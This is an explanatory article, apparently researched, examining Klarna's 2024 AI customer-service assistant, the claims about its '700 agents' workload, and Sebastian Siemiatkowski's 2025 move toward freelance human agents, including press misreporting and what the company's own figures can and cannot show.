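# Sebastian Siemiatkowski's 2025 return to human customer service at Klarna

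## Klarna's AI customer service before May 2025

Klarna is a payments company and bank based in Stockholm. Its main product is "buy now, pay later". A shopper receives the goods and pays Klarna afterwards, often in installments, while the shop pays Klarna a fee. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Niklas Adalberth and Victor Jacobsson founded it in 2005, and Siemiatkowski is its chief executive. At the end of 2024 Klarna had 93 million active users and 675,000 merchants in 26 countries, according to Banking Dive, which took the figures from Klarna's March 2025 filing to sell shares in New York. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of Klarna's customer service. The remark drew attention because he had spent about two years presenting Klarna as a model of what AI could do in place of people.

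### Who answered Klarna's customers

Most of the people who answered Klarna's customers worked for other firms. Filippa Bolz, Klarna's head of policy and communications, told Gizmodo in February 2024 that Klarna bought customer service from four or five large contractors, which together had more than 650,000 employees and served thousands of companies. At that time Klarna needed about 3,000 of these outsourced agents on average, who were not counted in its own headcount of roughly 4,000.

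Klarna had also employed some service staff directly before transferring them to outside companies. Payments Dive reported that about 500 jobs in 10 markets would go to two partners: Accenture, a professional services company, and Foundever, a Miami firm that runs customer service for other businesses. An earlier group had already gone to Foundever. A Klarna spokesperson said the workers would keep their roles, salaries and teams. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna's Quiet Second Leg* dates the transfers to 2023 and gives a total of 750 roles. Siemiatkowski said in early 2024 that Klarna employed no customer service agents, which had been true for only a matter of months.

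### The February 2024 announcement

Siemiatkowski tried ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022 and decided he wanted early access to whatever came next. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that held shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, helped him reach Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Klarna’s CEO embraced AI by telling OpenAI’s Sam Altman* that Siemiatkowski told Altman in 2023, "I want Klarna to be your favorite guinea pig."

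In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski said that one team at Klarna began by applying AI to disputes, where a customer says a parcel never came and the merchant says it did. The team built a tool that looked up the relevant documents and passed them to a language model along with the case, so that staff could decide faster. The team had a working version within two months, and about two months later it ran out of cases for the first time. In December 2023 a Klarna spokesperson told Vice that AI in disputes saved 60,000 hours of customer service time a year. That is a modest saving, equal to about 30 full-time jobs.

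The same team then tried letting the model answer customers directly. Klarna had a rule that customers must always know whether they were talking to a machine, but because of a bug, customers in a few thousand conversations did not know. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna read the transcripts and found the AI was doing a very good job in those conversations. Klarna's main condition for going further was that the AI's customer satisfaction score (the average rating customers give after a conversation) at least match that of human agents.

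Klarna announced its AI assistant on February 27, 2024, after it had been live for a month. OpenAI's client page, *Klarna*, lists the figures. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customer satisfaction was on par with that of human agents. Klarna said the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit in 2024.

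These were Klarna's own numbers, after a single month. Siemiatkowski partly explained the time saving on the podcast, where he gave the old average as 14 minutes instead of 11. Human agents often have several chats open at once, so customers wait between replies, and most of the gain came from removing that wait. He also said the assistant still did not resolve many complex queries well. If those went to people, the 2-minute average covers easier cases than the 11-minute average did.

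Customers could still choose a live agent, as Davies (2024) noted in *Klarna's AI bot is doing the work of 700 employees* the day after the announcement. Siemiatkowski said about 30% of customers did not use the assistant, most commonly because they typed "Agent" as soon as the chat opened. He attributed this mainly to years of bad chatbots at airlines and elsewhere, and expected the share to fall as people learned that Klarna's worked.

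### What "the work of 700 agents" measures

The 700 was an estimate of the drop in demand for agents, though many readers took it to be the number of people Klarna had dismissed. Siemiatkowski explained in an early 2024 interview, CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, that Klarna usually needed 3,000 outsourced agents but needed a little over 2,000 with the assistant running. According to Davies, a spokesperson put the new level more exactly at about 2,300, which matches a drop of 700. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its service contractors that year and what it now expected to pay them, or about $57,000 for each full-time agent equivalent.

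The assistant handled two thirds of the chats but reduced the need for agents by less than a quarter. Klarna did not publish an explanation for the difference. Most likely, the remaining agents kept the slow cases and the work that did not arrive by chat.

Quartz pointed out that Siemiatkowski had not shown how Klarna arrived at 700, and a rough calculation suggests that the number depends heavily on the method. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats come to about 420,000 hours, while 700 people working full time for a month supply about 112,000. The two agree only if an agent handles nearly four chats at once, or if many of the assistant's conversations would not have taken anyone 11 minutes. Either is possible. The figure is more useful as information about Klarna's purchasing, which the company knew well, than as a measure of how much human work the software did.

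The magazine Fast Company compared the number with Klarna's 2022 layoffs, which also came to roughly 700 people. HR Grapevine (2024) noted that Klarna had cut 10% of its staff in May 2022, with further departures that September. Bolz replied that the assistant was "in no way connected" to the layoffs. Siemiatkowski put the 2022 figure at around 800, blamed a change in investor sentiment, and told CBS News that none of those laid off were customer service agents. The dates support the denial, since the cuts came before ChatGPT existed. The claim that no agents were laid off rests on Siemiatkowski's word, because Klarna still had its own service staff in 2022 and could have cut some of them.

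The assistant's effect on the contractors' workers was less clear. Bolz said that when a client such as Klarna needs less support, the contractor assigns the agents to another client. Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that nobody had lost a job over the assistant, "as far as I know," but Quartz wrote that it remained to be seen whether AI would take jobs at the third-party firms. Klarna did not employ these agents and offered no figures on where they went. Shares in Teleperformance, one of the largest such contractors, fell 19% after the announcement, according to Outsource Accelerator.

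Klarna's accounts give a partial check on the savings. Spending on customer service and operations, which includes other operating work, fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Alex Johnson, who writes the newsletter Fintech Takes, observed that spending fell more in the year before the assistant was launched ($47 million) than in the year after ($37 million), and concluded that generative AI might have contributed less than Klarna had implied. The 2024 drop is close to the promised $40 million, though Siemiatkowski had measured that figure against a budget, not the previous year's spending. It seems that the assistant did save money, but that Klarna's service costs were already falling quickly for other reasons.

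### The hiring freeze and the fall in headcount

Klarna's own workforce was shrinking over the same period, and press coverage often treated this and the changes to customer service as one story. Siemiatkowski told the Telegraph that Klarna had stopped hiring anyone except engineers, because with tools like ChatGPT it needed "fewer people to do the same thing." TNW's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (2023) reported the freeze on December 4, and Siemiatkowski later said it had begun in October. Klarna planned no layoffs and would shrink by not replacing people who left. A spokesperson told Vice that this was a "wait-and-see approach" and that Klarna would look for further savings from AI before deciding how many people it needed.

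The filing of March 2025 shows the result:

| End of year | Full-time employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | |
| 2023 | 4,352 | −21% |
| 2024 | 3,422 | −21% |

In the filing, Klarna attributed the reduction to a decision to cut headcount and to its use of AI. The hiring freeze alone nearly accounts for the 2024 reduction. Siemiatkowski said about 20% of staff left each year, and at that rate a company of 4,352 that replaced almost no one would end the year with about 3,480.

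The 2023 drop is harder to credit to AI because the freeze covered only the last months of that year. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reported that a spokesperson said in February 2024 that adopting AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount in 2023. The transfers to Foundever and Accenture may explain much of the drop. If all 750 of those roles were on Klarna's payroll at the end of 2022, they make up more than a third of the 2,105 jobs lost from its headcount over the two years, and the people in them went on doing the same work for a different employer.

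Klarna's revenue rose 24% in 2024, to $2.8 billion, even as its staff shrank. The company made a profit of $21 million after losing $244 million the year before. So the smaller staff coped with the growth, whatever mix of AI, outsourcing and thrift made that possible.

### What Siemiatkowski said about AI and jobs

Siemiatkowski's public statements grew bolder through 2024. In August he told the Financial Times that Klarna spoke internally of getting down to about 2,000 employees, with no deadline, as Fortune (2024) reported. An AI-generated version of him presented Klarna's third-quarter results. He said he did this to show that AI could take over even the top jobs.

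On December 12, 2024, Siemiatkowski gave an interview to Bloomberg Television, which Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024) summarized the same day. In the interview he made his best-known statement, that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do." *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes the passage at more length, including his slight qualification that the open question was how to apply the technology. He also said that employees welcomed the shift because Klarna had promised them part of the savings in higher pay.

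The sentence caused a stir, and in early January 2025 he defended it on X. He argued that human work consists of reasoning combined with knowledge and experience, and that the decisive breakthrough, reasoning by computer, had already happened. He concluded that AI was capable of "doing all our jobs, my own included" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Siemiatkowski had a commercial reason to talk this way. Klarna's valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion a year later, and in November 2024 the company confidentially submitted draft papers for a share listing. In December 2023, Vice had written that Wall Street was very enthusiastic about AI and that a company betting on it stood to benefit. Prospective shareholders were part of the audience for his statements, though that does not make them insincere.

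Siemiatkowski was more careful about customer service. When asked on the Sequoia Capital podcast whether AI would replace the whole department, he said there was "no chance that the human agents are going away anytime soon," because some customers would always prefer a person and Klarna wanted to serve them too. He had told CBS News much the same. These remarks got far less attention than the 700-agent figure or the claim about all human jobs.

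In February 2025 Siemiatkowski made this point in public again, more strongly, writing on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans!" Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, treats the post as the first mention of Klarna's change of direction. Soon after the March filing, Johnson wondered in Fintech Takes whether Siemiatkowski had changed his mind a bit about AI in customer service. The Bloomberg interview that made the change famous came about three months after the post.

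## The May 2025 interview and the plan for remote freelance agents

Bloomberg published its interview with Siemiatkowski on May 8, 2025. He spoke at Klarna's headquarters in Stockholm, about a month after the company paused its plan to sell shares in New York. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) carries Bloomberg's article in full. The article is short and contains a few sentences from Siemiatkowski and a good deal of summary by the reporter.

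### His words and Bloomberg's

The best-known phrase from the interview, "gone too far," is Bloomberg's wording. It appears in none of the article's quotes from Siemiatkowski, though he may have said something similar to the reporter. The article opens by reporting that he believed his pursuit of cost-cutting, fueled by advances in AI, had gone too far. A revised version published the same day, Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), narrowed the sentence to cost-cutting "in customer service."

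Later reports often attributed Bloomberg's wording to Siemiatkowski himself. McKay, in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, quoted "went too far" as Siemiatkowski's own words about automation. The trade publication CX Dive wrote that he had acknowledged going "too far in the wrong direction with AI," although Bloomberg's sentence was about cost-cutting.

The following direct quotes from Bloomberg's interview are more hedged, and none mentions AI. Siemiatkowski said that cost "unfortunately seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing "this," and that "what you end up having is lower quality." He said that "really investing in the quality of the human support" was the way forward for Klarna. He also said it was critical for the brand and the company to be clear with customers "that there will be always a human if you want."

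Customers could already reach the contractors' agents, as heise online's *After AI offensive* pointed out, so the promise of a human was not entirely new. Siemiatkowski was committing Klarna to keep that option and make it clear to customers. He did not say in the interview whether it would always be free. In June, *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) reported his prediction that talking to a real person would become "a VIP thing" for which customers might pay a premium. A surcharge would be hard to reconcile with his promise of "always a human if you want."

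### What the admission covers

Siemiatkowski said that cost had weighed too heavily in "organizing this," which could mean the way Klarna brought AI into customer service or the way it bought human support from contractors.

Many journalists assumed Siemiatkowski meant AI. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, wrote that "the AI approach" had led to lower quality. Bloomberg's article encourages this reading by placing the quotation just after a paragraph on the hiring freeze and the AI assistant, described as doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and introducing it with the statement that "that strategy" no longer fit. Klarna's spokesperson Clare Nordstrom also described the change as the next stage of an AI strategy, telling CX Dive that "AI gives us speed. Talent gives us empathy."

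The best evidence for the AI reading came four months later. In Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), Siemiatkowski said, "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," and added that Klarna had been trying to correct course for six months. Reuters presented "that" as the use of AI to cut costs at the expense of service and products. This is close to the admission reporters had attributed to him in May, but readers must again rely on the reporter to know what he was talking about. The article also covered job cuts, marketing and Klarna's decision to drop the software supplier Salesforce, so the remark was probably about more than customer service.

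Siemiatkowski's next sentence in the Bloomberg interview supports the outsourcing reading, because it is about the quality of human support. His plan supports it too, since he proposed replacing the outsourced agents but not taking any work away from the AI assistant. Bloomberg reported as background that in its leaner years Klarna "outsourced more of its operations and turned its focus to AI," so the strategy that no longer fit had also included outsourcing.

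Siemiatkowski's later explanations also support this reading. On May 16, Kantrowitz reported in *Klarna CEO* (2025) that Klarna was hiring people for "higher-end conversations that it previously outsourced." The AI assistant was by then doing the work of about 800 full-time agents, up from 700. Klarna probably wouldn't have given the assistant more work if it blamed it for poor service. Siemiatkowski was responding to headlines about a failed AI project and had a reason to protect Klarna's reputation before a share sale, but he had already described the plan to replace the contractors' agents in the original interview, before those headlines appeared.

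Klarna's published figures fit poorly with "lower quality" on either reading. HRD's *Klarna 'course-correct' after aggressive AI adoption* quotes the company's May 2025 statement that customer service costs per transaction had fallen 40% since early 2023 "whilst maintaining customer satisfaction levels." Fisher noticed the conflict and suggested either that the numbers had since worsened or that the published measures missed the damage.

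Satisfaction may also have held steady at an unimpressive level. Klarna's benchmark for the AI assistant was the score of its human agents, mostly outsourced workers whose quality Siemiatkowski now wanted to improve. Matching their score would not prove that either was good. Nor had the assistant replaced an especially good automated service. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (Floyd March, 2025) reports Siemiatkowski's admission that Klarna "was not necessarily the best company in the world" at automated phone menus and pages of frequently asked questions.

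On balance, the outsourcing reading fits Siemiatkowski's words in May better. But outsourcing and AI cannot be separated completely, because Klarna turned to both to spend less, and its AI savings came out of what it paid its contractors. Siemiatkowski did not separate them in 2026 either. According to CX Dive, he said there had been "too much focus on cost" in how Klarna set up its customer service, but he did not say that the AI assistant gave customers bad answers.

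### How buying on cost can lower quality

In a podcast interview that Floyd March summarized, Siemiatkowski said customer service had long relied on outsourced agents who had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates." Klarna now wanted skilled agents who understood and loved the product.

A company can end up with agents of the kind he described if it chooses contractors by the price of each customer contact. A contractor can lower that price by keeping training short, giving agents ready-made replies and having each agent handle several chats at once. This works well enough for common questions. When the question is unusual, an agent who does not know the product can only send the nearest template, and the customer has to write again. The second message counts as another cheap contact, so the average cost per contact stays low even though the problem remains. Contractors also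 move agents between clients, so they have little reason to teach anyone a single client's product in depth.

Automated service can go wrong in a similar way. Mitchell (2026) argues in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that service teams rely too much on cost measures such as containment (the share of contacts that end without reaching a person) and deflection (the share steered away from agents). Both measures can improve when a frustrated customer gives up.

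The AI assistant probably made the weakness of scripted agents more visible. It took over simple questions, such as whether a payment had gone through, and left human agents with more of the cases where templates work worst. Siemiatkowski said that customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied with a skilled human agent. He did not say in the Bloomberg interview how Klarna paid its contractors, so it is uncertain how closely this account matches Klarna's contracts.

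### The trial

Siemiatkowski planned what he called "an Uber type of setup," in which agents would log in and work remotely. Two agents were already answering customers this way when he spoke to Bloomberg. He hoped to attract students and people in rural areas, and he said that "tons of Klarna users" were passionate about the company and would enjoy working for it. Nordstrom told CX Dive that the intended recruits were "highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs," who would also give Klarna feedback on its products.

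The long-term aim was to replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna then used through contractors. If Klarna still needed about 2,300 of them, as it had said in early 2024, the two people in the trial made up fewer than one in a thousand. Siemiatkowski gave no date for the replacement or target for the next stage.

Klarna had begun recruiting well before the interview. Its advertisement for the job, *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2025), appeared on March 13, which fits Siemiatkowski's remark to Reuters in September that the change of course was about six months old. The job was open to experienced customer service workers, people with a background in fields such as finance or operations, and university students in at least their second year. Klarna also asked for someone who used its service. Another Klarna advertisement for similar work, *Freelance Operations Consultant*,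 listed no rate of pay and had stricter requirements. It was aimed at people who had mastered their craft by, for example, earning an advanced degree, building a business or pioneering research.

In both advertisements, Klarna sought native Swedish speakers who would work from Sweden. Klarna operated in 26 countries, so the trial could show whether the model worked for Swedish customers but not whether it could find similar people for its other markets.

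### Terms of the freelance job

The March posting offered 400 Swedish kronor an hour, about $41 at the time, with bonuses that could raise the total to 1,000 kronor. Agents would answer customers by phone, chat and email, and could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden.

Klarna was removing the contractor and dealing with the agents directly, but it was hiring them as freelancers. The posting describes "a freelance role" and gives the employment type as "Contract," and a Klarna spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was hiring freelance agents for its "outsourcing division." Bloomberg was therefore only partly right to call the recruits "employees," as were Fisher and heise online in describing the plan as insourcing, meaning that Klarna would bring the work back onto its own staff.

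Freelance status puts some of the costs and paperwork on the worker. Agents had to supply a Windows computer less than five years old, a headset and a fast, stable internet connection. The October version, Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant (Fully Remote - Sweden)* (2025), calls the job a "freelance consultant role" and requires F-skatt, the Swedish tax status for self-employed people, and a physical security key for logging in. None of these postings offers sick pay, paid holiday or a guaranteed number of hours.

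The pay suggests that Klarna was not simply looking for cheaper labor. At 400 kronor an hour, 1,800 hours of work would cost about $74,000 before bonuses, while Klarna's 2024 figures implied a saving of about $57,000 for each full-time agent equivalent. The comparison is rough, since the $57,000 is an average across countries and Swedish labor is expensive. Even so, it counts against Fisher's suggestion that Klarna might partly want to save money by cutting out the middleman. Klarna could still gain if better agents settled more cases the first time.

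Fisher also doubted that gig work, in which people choose their own shifts, suited agents who would handle the harder questions. Someone who works a few hours a week has less chance to learn how unusual cases work. Klarna's preference for its own users partly addresses this, because they already know something about the product, but paying with an app does not teach anyone how to settle a disputed refund. Klarna seems to have run into this problem. In a June 2026 posting for the same role, it asked for about 100 hours a month and noted that those who worked at least 25 hours a week tended to perform best.

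### The staffing forecast

In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna's own workforce to keep shrinking, from about 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, with natural attrition continuing at 20%. According to ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*, he had earlier explained that rate by saying that people stay about five years. The forecast implies a slightly lower rate, about 17%, which is within the range of 15% to 20% that he gave CNBC the same month.

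The forecast was reasonable given how fast people were leaving. In June, Siemiatkowski told Edgecliffe-Johnson that Klarna was shrinking by 10 to 15 people a week. That is 520 to 780 a year, enough to bring a staff of 3,000 down to 2,500 or lower. But the 3,000 was probably a round number. Klarna had reported 3,422 employees at the end of 2024, and at 10 to 15 departures a week it would still have had more than 3,100 in early May.

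He also thought the decline might speed up as the technology improved. When Bloomberg asked when that could happen, he compared himself to Elon Musk, "always wanting to say it's going to happen tomorrow," then said it was very likely within 12 months. Klarna was also rebuilding its software around AI, and he hoped to offer a first version of a digital financial assistant that year. He said the assistant might eventually negotiate interest rates and insurance premiums for customers.

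Bloomberg described Klarna as having "returned to hiring" while its staff numbers fell. Klarna's spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was still not replacing employees who left, and that the freelance agents were the only exception. Neither the freelancers nor the outsourced agents they were meant to replace counted as Klarna employees, so Klarna could recruit thousands of new agents without adding to its headcount.

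## How the press read the interview and how Klarna replied

Most of the May 2025 coverage drew on the Bloomberg interview, and few outlets added reporting of their own. Within about two weeks, outlets were describing a trial with two agents as the story of a company that fired 700 people, angered its customers and then asked the same people to come back. Klarna began disputing parts of this account the day after the interview, and Siemiatkowski was still doing so in June 2026.

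### How the story grew

Fortune published Ivanova's report on the morning of May 9, with a headline in which Klarna "flips from AI-first to hiring people again." The article discussed Klarna alongside an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives. In the survey, only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and just 16% had been extended across the whole business. Nearly two thirds of the executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The survey covered companies in general, so it could not show whether Klarna's project had failed. About six hours later, Fortune added a comment from Klarna's spokesperson, "we're very much still AI-first," but kept "flips" in the headline.

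Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI* described a "human hiring spree," although the hiring amounted to two people. It also wrote that the AI assistant was doing the work of "700 really bad agents," based on Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality and on general surveys about chatbots. Gizmodo reported that Klarna's headcount had already dropped from 3,800 to 2,000, but 2,000 was a long-term aim, and Klarna had 3,422 employees at the end of 2024. Gizmodo correctly noted that the "Uber type of setup" looked like contract work, which many other reports missed.

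Wilkins wrote on the technology site Futurism on May 13 that Klarna's AI agents "couldn't quite hack it" (*Company Regrets Replacing All Those Pesky Human Workers With AI*). IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* follows that article closely, citing the same three studies in the same order, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Its headline added that Klarna was "scrambling to rehire" people after a "customer backlash." VICE's report also cites two of the three studies, neither of which involved Klarna. In one, more than 55% of British business leaders who had rushed to replace workers with AI regretted it. In the other, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University staffed a mock software company with AI workers, the best of which finished 24% of its tasks.

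### Layoffs and rehiring

The claim that Klarna dismissed 700 agents is false. Republic World's *FinTech Company Klarna Fires 700 in AI Shift* makes it most bluntly, and the headline adds that the company was hiring humans after a "$40B loss." Klarna had estimated that it no longer needed outsourced work equal to that of 700 agents. The $40 billion appears to be the fall in Klarna's valuation between 2021 and 2022, before the AI assistant existed.

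Mousicos (2025), in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, made a different mistake, writing that Klarna laid off around 700 employees in 2022 "to make way for the new technology." The BBC's *Klarna to cut 10% of staff as it warns of recession*, published at the time, reports that Klarna blamed rising prices, weaker consumer sentiment and the war in Ukraine. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. The number of people laid off and the number whose work Klarna said its AI could do, both about 700, had already caused confusion in February 2024, when Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People* put both in one headline.

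The 40% in the IBTimes UK headline has a better basis. Klarna's headcount fell 38% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and Kantrowitz noted that Siemiatkowski had said AI helped reduce it by 40%. But "slashed for AI" leaves out the people who moved to contractors and those who left through ordinary attrition. Siemiatkowski also told Edgecliffe-Johnson that his overhiring was partly to blame for the losses that led Klarna to shrink. Still, he had spent two years giving AI much of the credit for the reduction, so it is hard to fault reporters for repeating that claim.

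No evidence supports the claim that Klarna rehired the same people. In the headline of *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* (2025), the Independent wrote that the company wanted "some of them back," and it kept that headline when it later amended the article to correct the timeline. VICE wrote, without giving a source, that Klarna was "asking some of those same humans to return." For the trial, Klarna was looking for students, professionals and Klarna users in Sweden. Klarna had employed a few hundred service workers before transferring them to contractors in 2023, so a former employee could conceivably have applied, but none of these reports identified one.

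What happened to the contractors' workers is less certain. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), Siemiatkowski said that "nobody lost their job," dropping his 2024 qualification, "as far as I know," but he still gave no figures from the contractors.

### Whether customers revolted

Several outlets reported that customers had turned against the AI assistant, but none gave evidence from Klarna's customers. Mousicos referred to "reports of customer dissatisfaction" without citing any, and VICE wrote of "a rough stretch of customer frustration." Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that customers had "increasingly voiced frustration" over impersonal service and limited access to people. She gave no numbers, and the article does not give the basis for her claim.

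The claim then appeared in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Klarna CEO Warns AI-Driven Job Losses May Trigger Recession* classifies Klarna's use of AI as an incident that harmed customers, citing "a surge in customer complaints" and the company's "rehiring of humans." A notice on the page states that this text is AI-generated and should not be treated as the OECD's official view. The text relies on an unnamed news article and presents the supposed rehiring as confirmation of the harm. A reader who found the entry through the OECD's website could easily mistake it for an independent finding.

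Many people dislike service chatbots. Gizmodo cited one study in which more than four in five people would rather wait for a human than get an immediate answer from a bot. It also cited a survey by the research firm Gartner in which about two thirds preferred that companies not use AI for customer service. These results make complaints at Klarna plausible, but they cannot show that complaints rose or that Klarna's assistant was as bad as the bots people had in mind.

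Ivanova quoted Gergely Orosz, a technology writer whose 2024 test of the assistant is the closest thing to outside evidence. Orosz called it "underwhelming" because it recited Klarna's help documents and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not making things up. One person's test is thin evidence, but it suggests that the assistant was limited and that customers could easily get past it to reach a person.

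### Klarna's first replies

Klarna's spokespeople denied that the company was withdrawing AI. One told the news site SFGATE that Klarna meant the trial to complement AI and that it did not "signal a reversal." Mousicos quotes a similar Klarna statement that called the trial "a dual-track approach" and "not a step back from automation." Clare Nordstrom, a Klarna spokesperson, told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two thirds of customer inquiries.

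Siemiatkowski gave a fuller answer on May 16 in his interview with Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology. He said that the headlines were wrong and that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. He said it was also "eating up into level-two support," meaning the harder cases that first-line agents usually pass on. It could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do at launch. He expected the number of full-time agents whose work it did to keep rising.

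The 1.3 million errands are hard to reconcile with the 2.3 million conversations Klarna reported for the assistant's first month. It seems more likely that the two figures count different things, since one errand can take several conversations, than that the assistant had become less busy, because its share of chats had stayed at two thirds while Klarna's business grew. The new figures are also easier to believe, because 800 full-time people would each have to handle just under two errands at once to complete 1.3 million at 11 minutes each, compared with nearly four conversations at once under the 2024 figures.

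Klarna's other figures added little. It gave Kantrowitz the same resolution time, drop in repeat inquiries and satisfaction score (on par with human agents) as in its February 2024 announcement. Nordstrom's claim that response times had improved by 82% also matches the launch figures, since a fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%. Klarna was probably repeating those figures, though it may have measured everything again and got the same results.

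The claim that Klarna withdrew its AI is false. The figures for the assistant's workload come from Klarna itself, but no outlet reported that the company had taken any task away from the assistant, and Siemiatkowski had not proposed doing so. He conceded to Kantrowitz that he tends to predict things too early, and said people could put him "in the Elon Musk box" of expecting in three months what would probably take three years.

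### What equal satisfaction scores can show

Klarna mainly answered the charge of poor quality by claiming that customers rated the AI assistant and human agents equally. This is a weak answer because the assistant handled most of the simple questions and human agents received more of the difficult ones, which tend to leave customers less happy whoever answers.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose customers rate each conversation from 1 to 5:

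| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 90% of its cases, rated 4.5 | 10% of its cases, rated 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Human agents | 25% of their cases, rated 4.9 | 75% of their cases, rated 4.1 | 4.3 |

The assistant's average is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.3, and the human average is 0.25 × 4.9 + 0.75 × 4.1 = 4.3. The averages are equal even though people do better on both kinds of case, a kind of distortion statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

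In this example, moving chats to the assistant has lowered the quality of service. If the assistant takes two thirds of all chats, about 68% of all chats are easy and 32% are hard. If human agents answered all of them and got the same ratings as now for each kind of case, their average would be about 4.65, compared with an overall average of 4.3 with the assistant.

Different invented ratings give the opposite result. Suppose people score 4.0 on easy cases, perhaps because customers have to wait, and 4.4 on hard ones. The human average is still 4.3, but people answering every chat would average about 4.13, so the assistant has improved the service. This version is closer to Siemiatkowski's account in a podcast interview, which March summarized on May 20. He said that AI often handled basic tasks more efficiently than people and that skilled agents did better on complex ones.

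Equal averages therefore do not show whether quality fell. It would be more useful to compare scores for the same kind of case, or the average across all service before and after the assistant arrived. Klarna made the second comparison in May 2025, when it said it had maintained satisfaction since early 2023, but that month's reports do not include the scores. Those scores would still leave out customers who gave up without leaving a rating. If the assistant quickly passes customers it cannot help to a human agent, as it did with Orosz, their final rating may also go to the agent.

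### Human service as "a VIP thing"

In posts on X on May 30, quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, Siemiatkowski gave the plan a name, saying that Klarna had launched an "always human" initiative. He wrote that it gave "more of our employees" more time for difficult problems and complaints and made Klarna less dependent on outsourcing. Asked where AI was leading Klarna to hire more, he named sales and "everything customer facing." Three weeks earlier, a spokesperson had told Fortune that the freelance agents were the only exception to the hiring freeze. Klarna had either loosened the freeze since then or was describing it inconsistently.

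On June 4, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reported on Siemiatkowski's talk at SXSW London, a technology and culture festival. He responded to the headlines by quoting something his wife had taught him: "Two things can be true at the same time." He said Klarna could use AI to remove dull manual work and still promise customers a human connection. He also said that human customer service was "always going to be a VIP thing" and compared it to hand-stitched clothing, which people pay more for. In a Semafor article published on June 13, he told Edgecliffe-Johnson that AI could pretend to be empathetic but that "at the core, people crave human connection."

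ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* objected that this would create two tiers of service, with a person for customers with money and "a soulless chatbot" for everyone else. The article questions who would pay to speak to someone about a refund for a product they had already bought. It also cites a conversation in late 2022 with Bernhard Schaffrik, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who had described much the same model, in which cheap products come with chatbots only and a human touch costs extra. Schaffrik thought this could bring short-term profit but questioned what it would do to a company's reputation.

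The objection is sound if Klarna planned to charge for access to people, but the evidence that it did is slight. Siemiatkowski's quoted words are "a VIP thing." Edgecliffe-Johnson's paraphrase suggested that customers might pay a premium, and ITPro inferred a paid service from the word "VIP" and the clothing comparison. ITPro acknowledged that Siemiatkowski had not worked out the details in public. None of these reports mentions a fee or a date for introducing one.

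Siemiatkowski's later remarks suggest that he meant service that feels special but is open to anyone. In a 2026 podcast interview summarized by CX Dive, he called AI "the cheap customer service" that everyone would get and human contact the "VIP experience," but said Klarna should offer human contact to "everyone who wants a human connection." That year he also told Semafor that customers who felt a decision was unfair could reasonably refuse to accept it from a robot and should be entitled to a person. Explaining refusals was one of the harder tasks the AI assistant had taken on by May 2025, so the promise of a person matters most in cases that the AI now handles first.

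Klarna can offer a premium service and still promise "always a human" as long as every customer can reach a competent person for free and the fee buys something extra, such as a dedicated agent, rather than the conversation itself. Even with that promise, Klarna could end up with two tiers without charging anyone, by making ordinary customers wait longer or click through more steps before they reach a person. ITPro complained about such obstacles in automated phone lines.

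## What Klarna did from late 2025 to the end of 2026

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski promised that the AI assistant would take on more customer service work and that the human service behind it would improve. Over the next year and a half, Klarna published several figures relevant to the first promise, but the evidence for the second is mostly Siemiatkowski's own description.

### The AI assistant's workload

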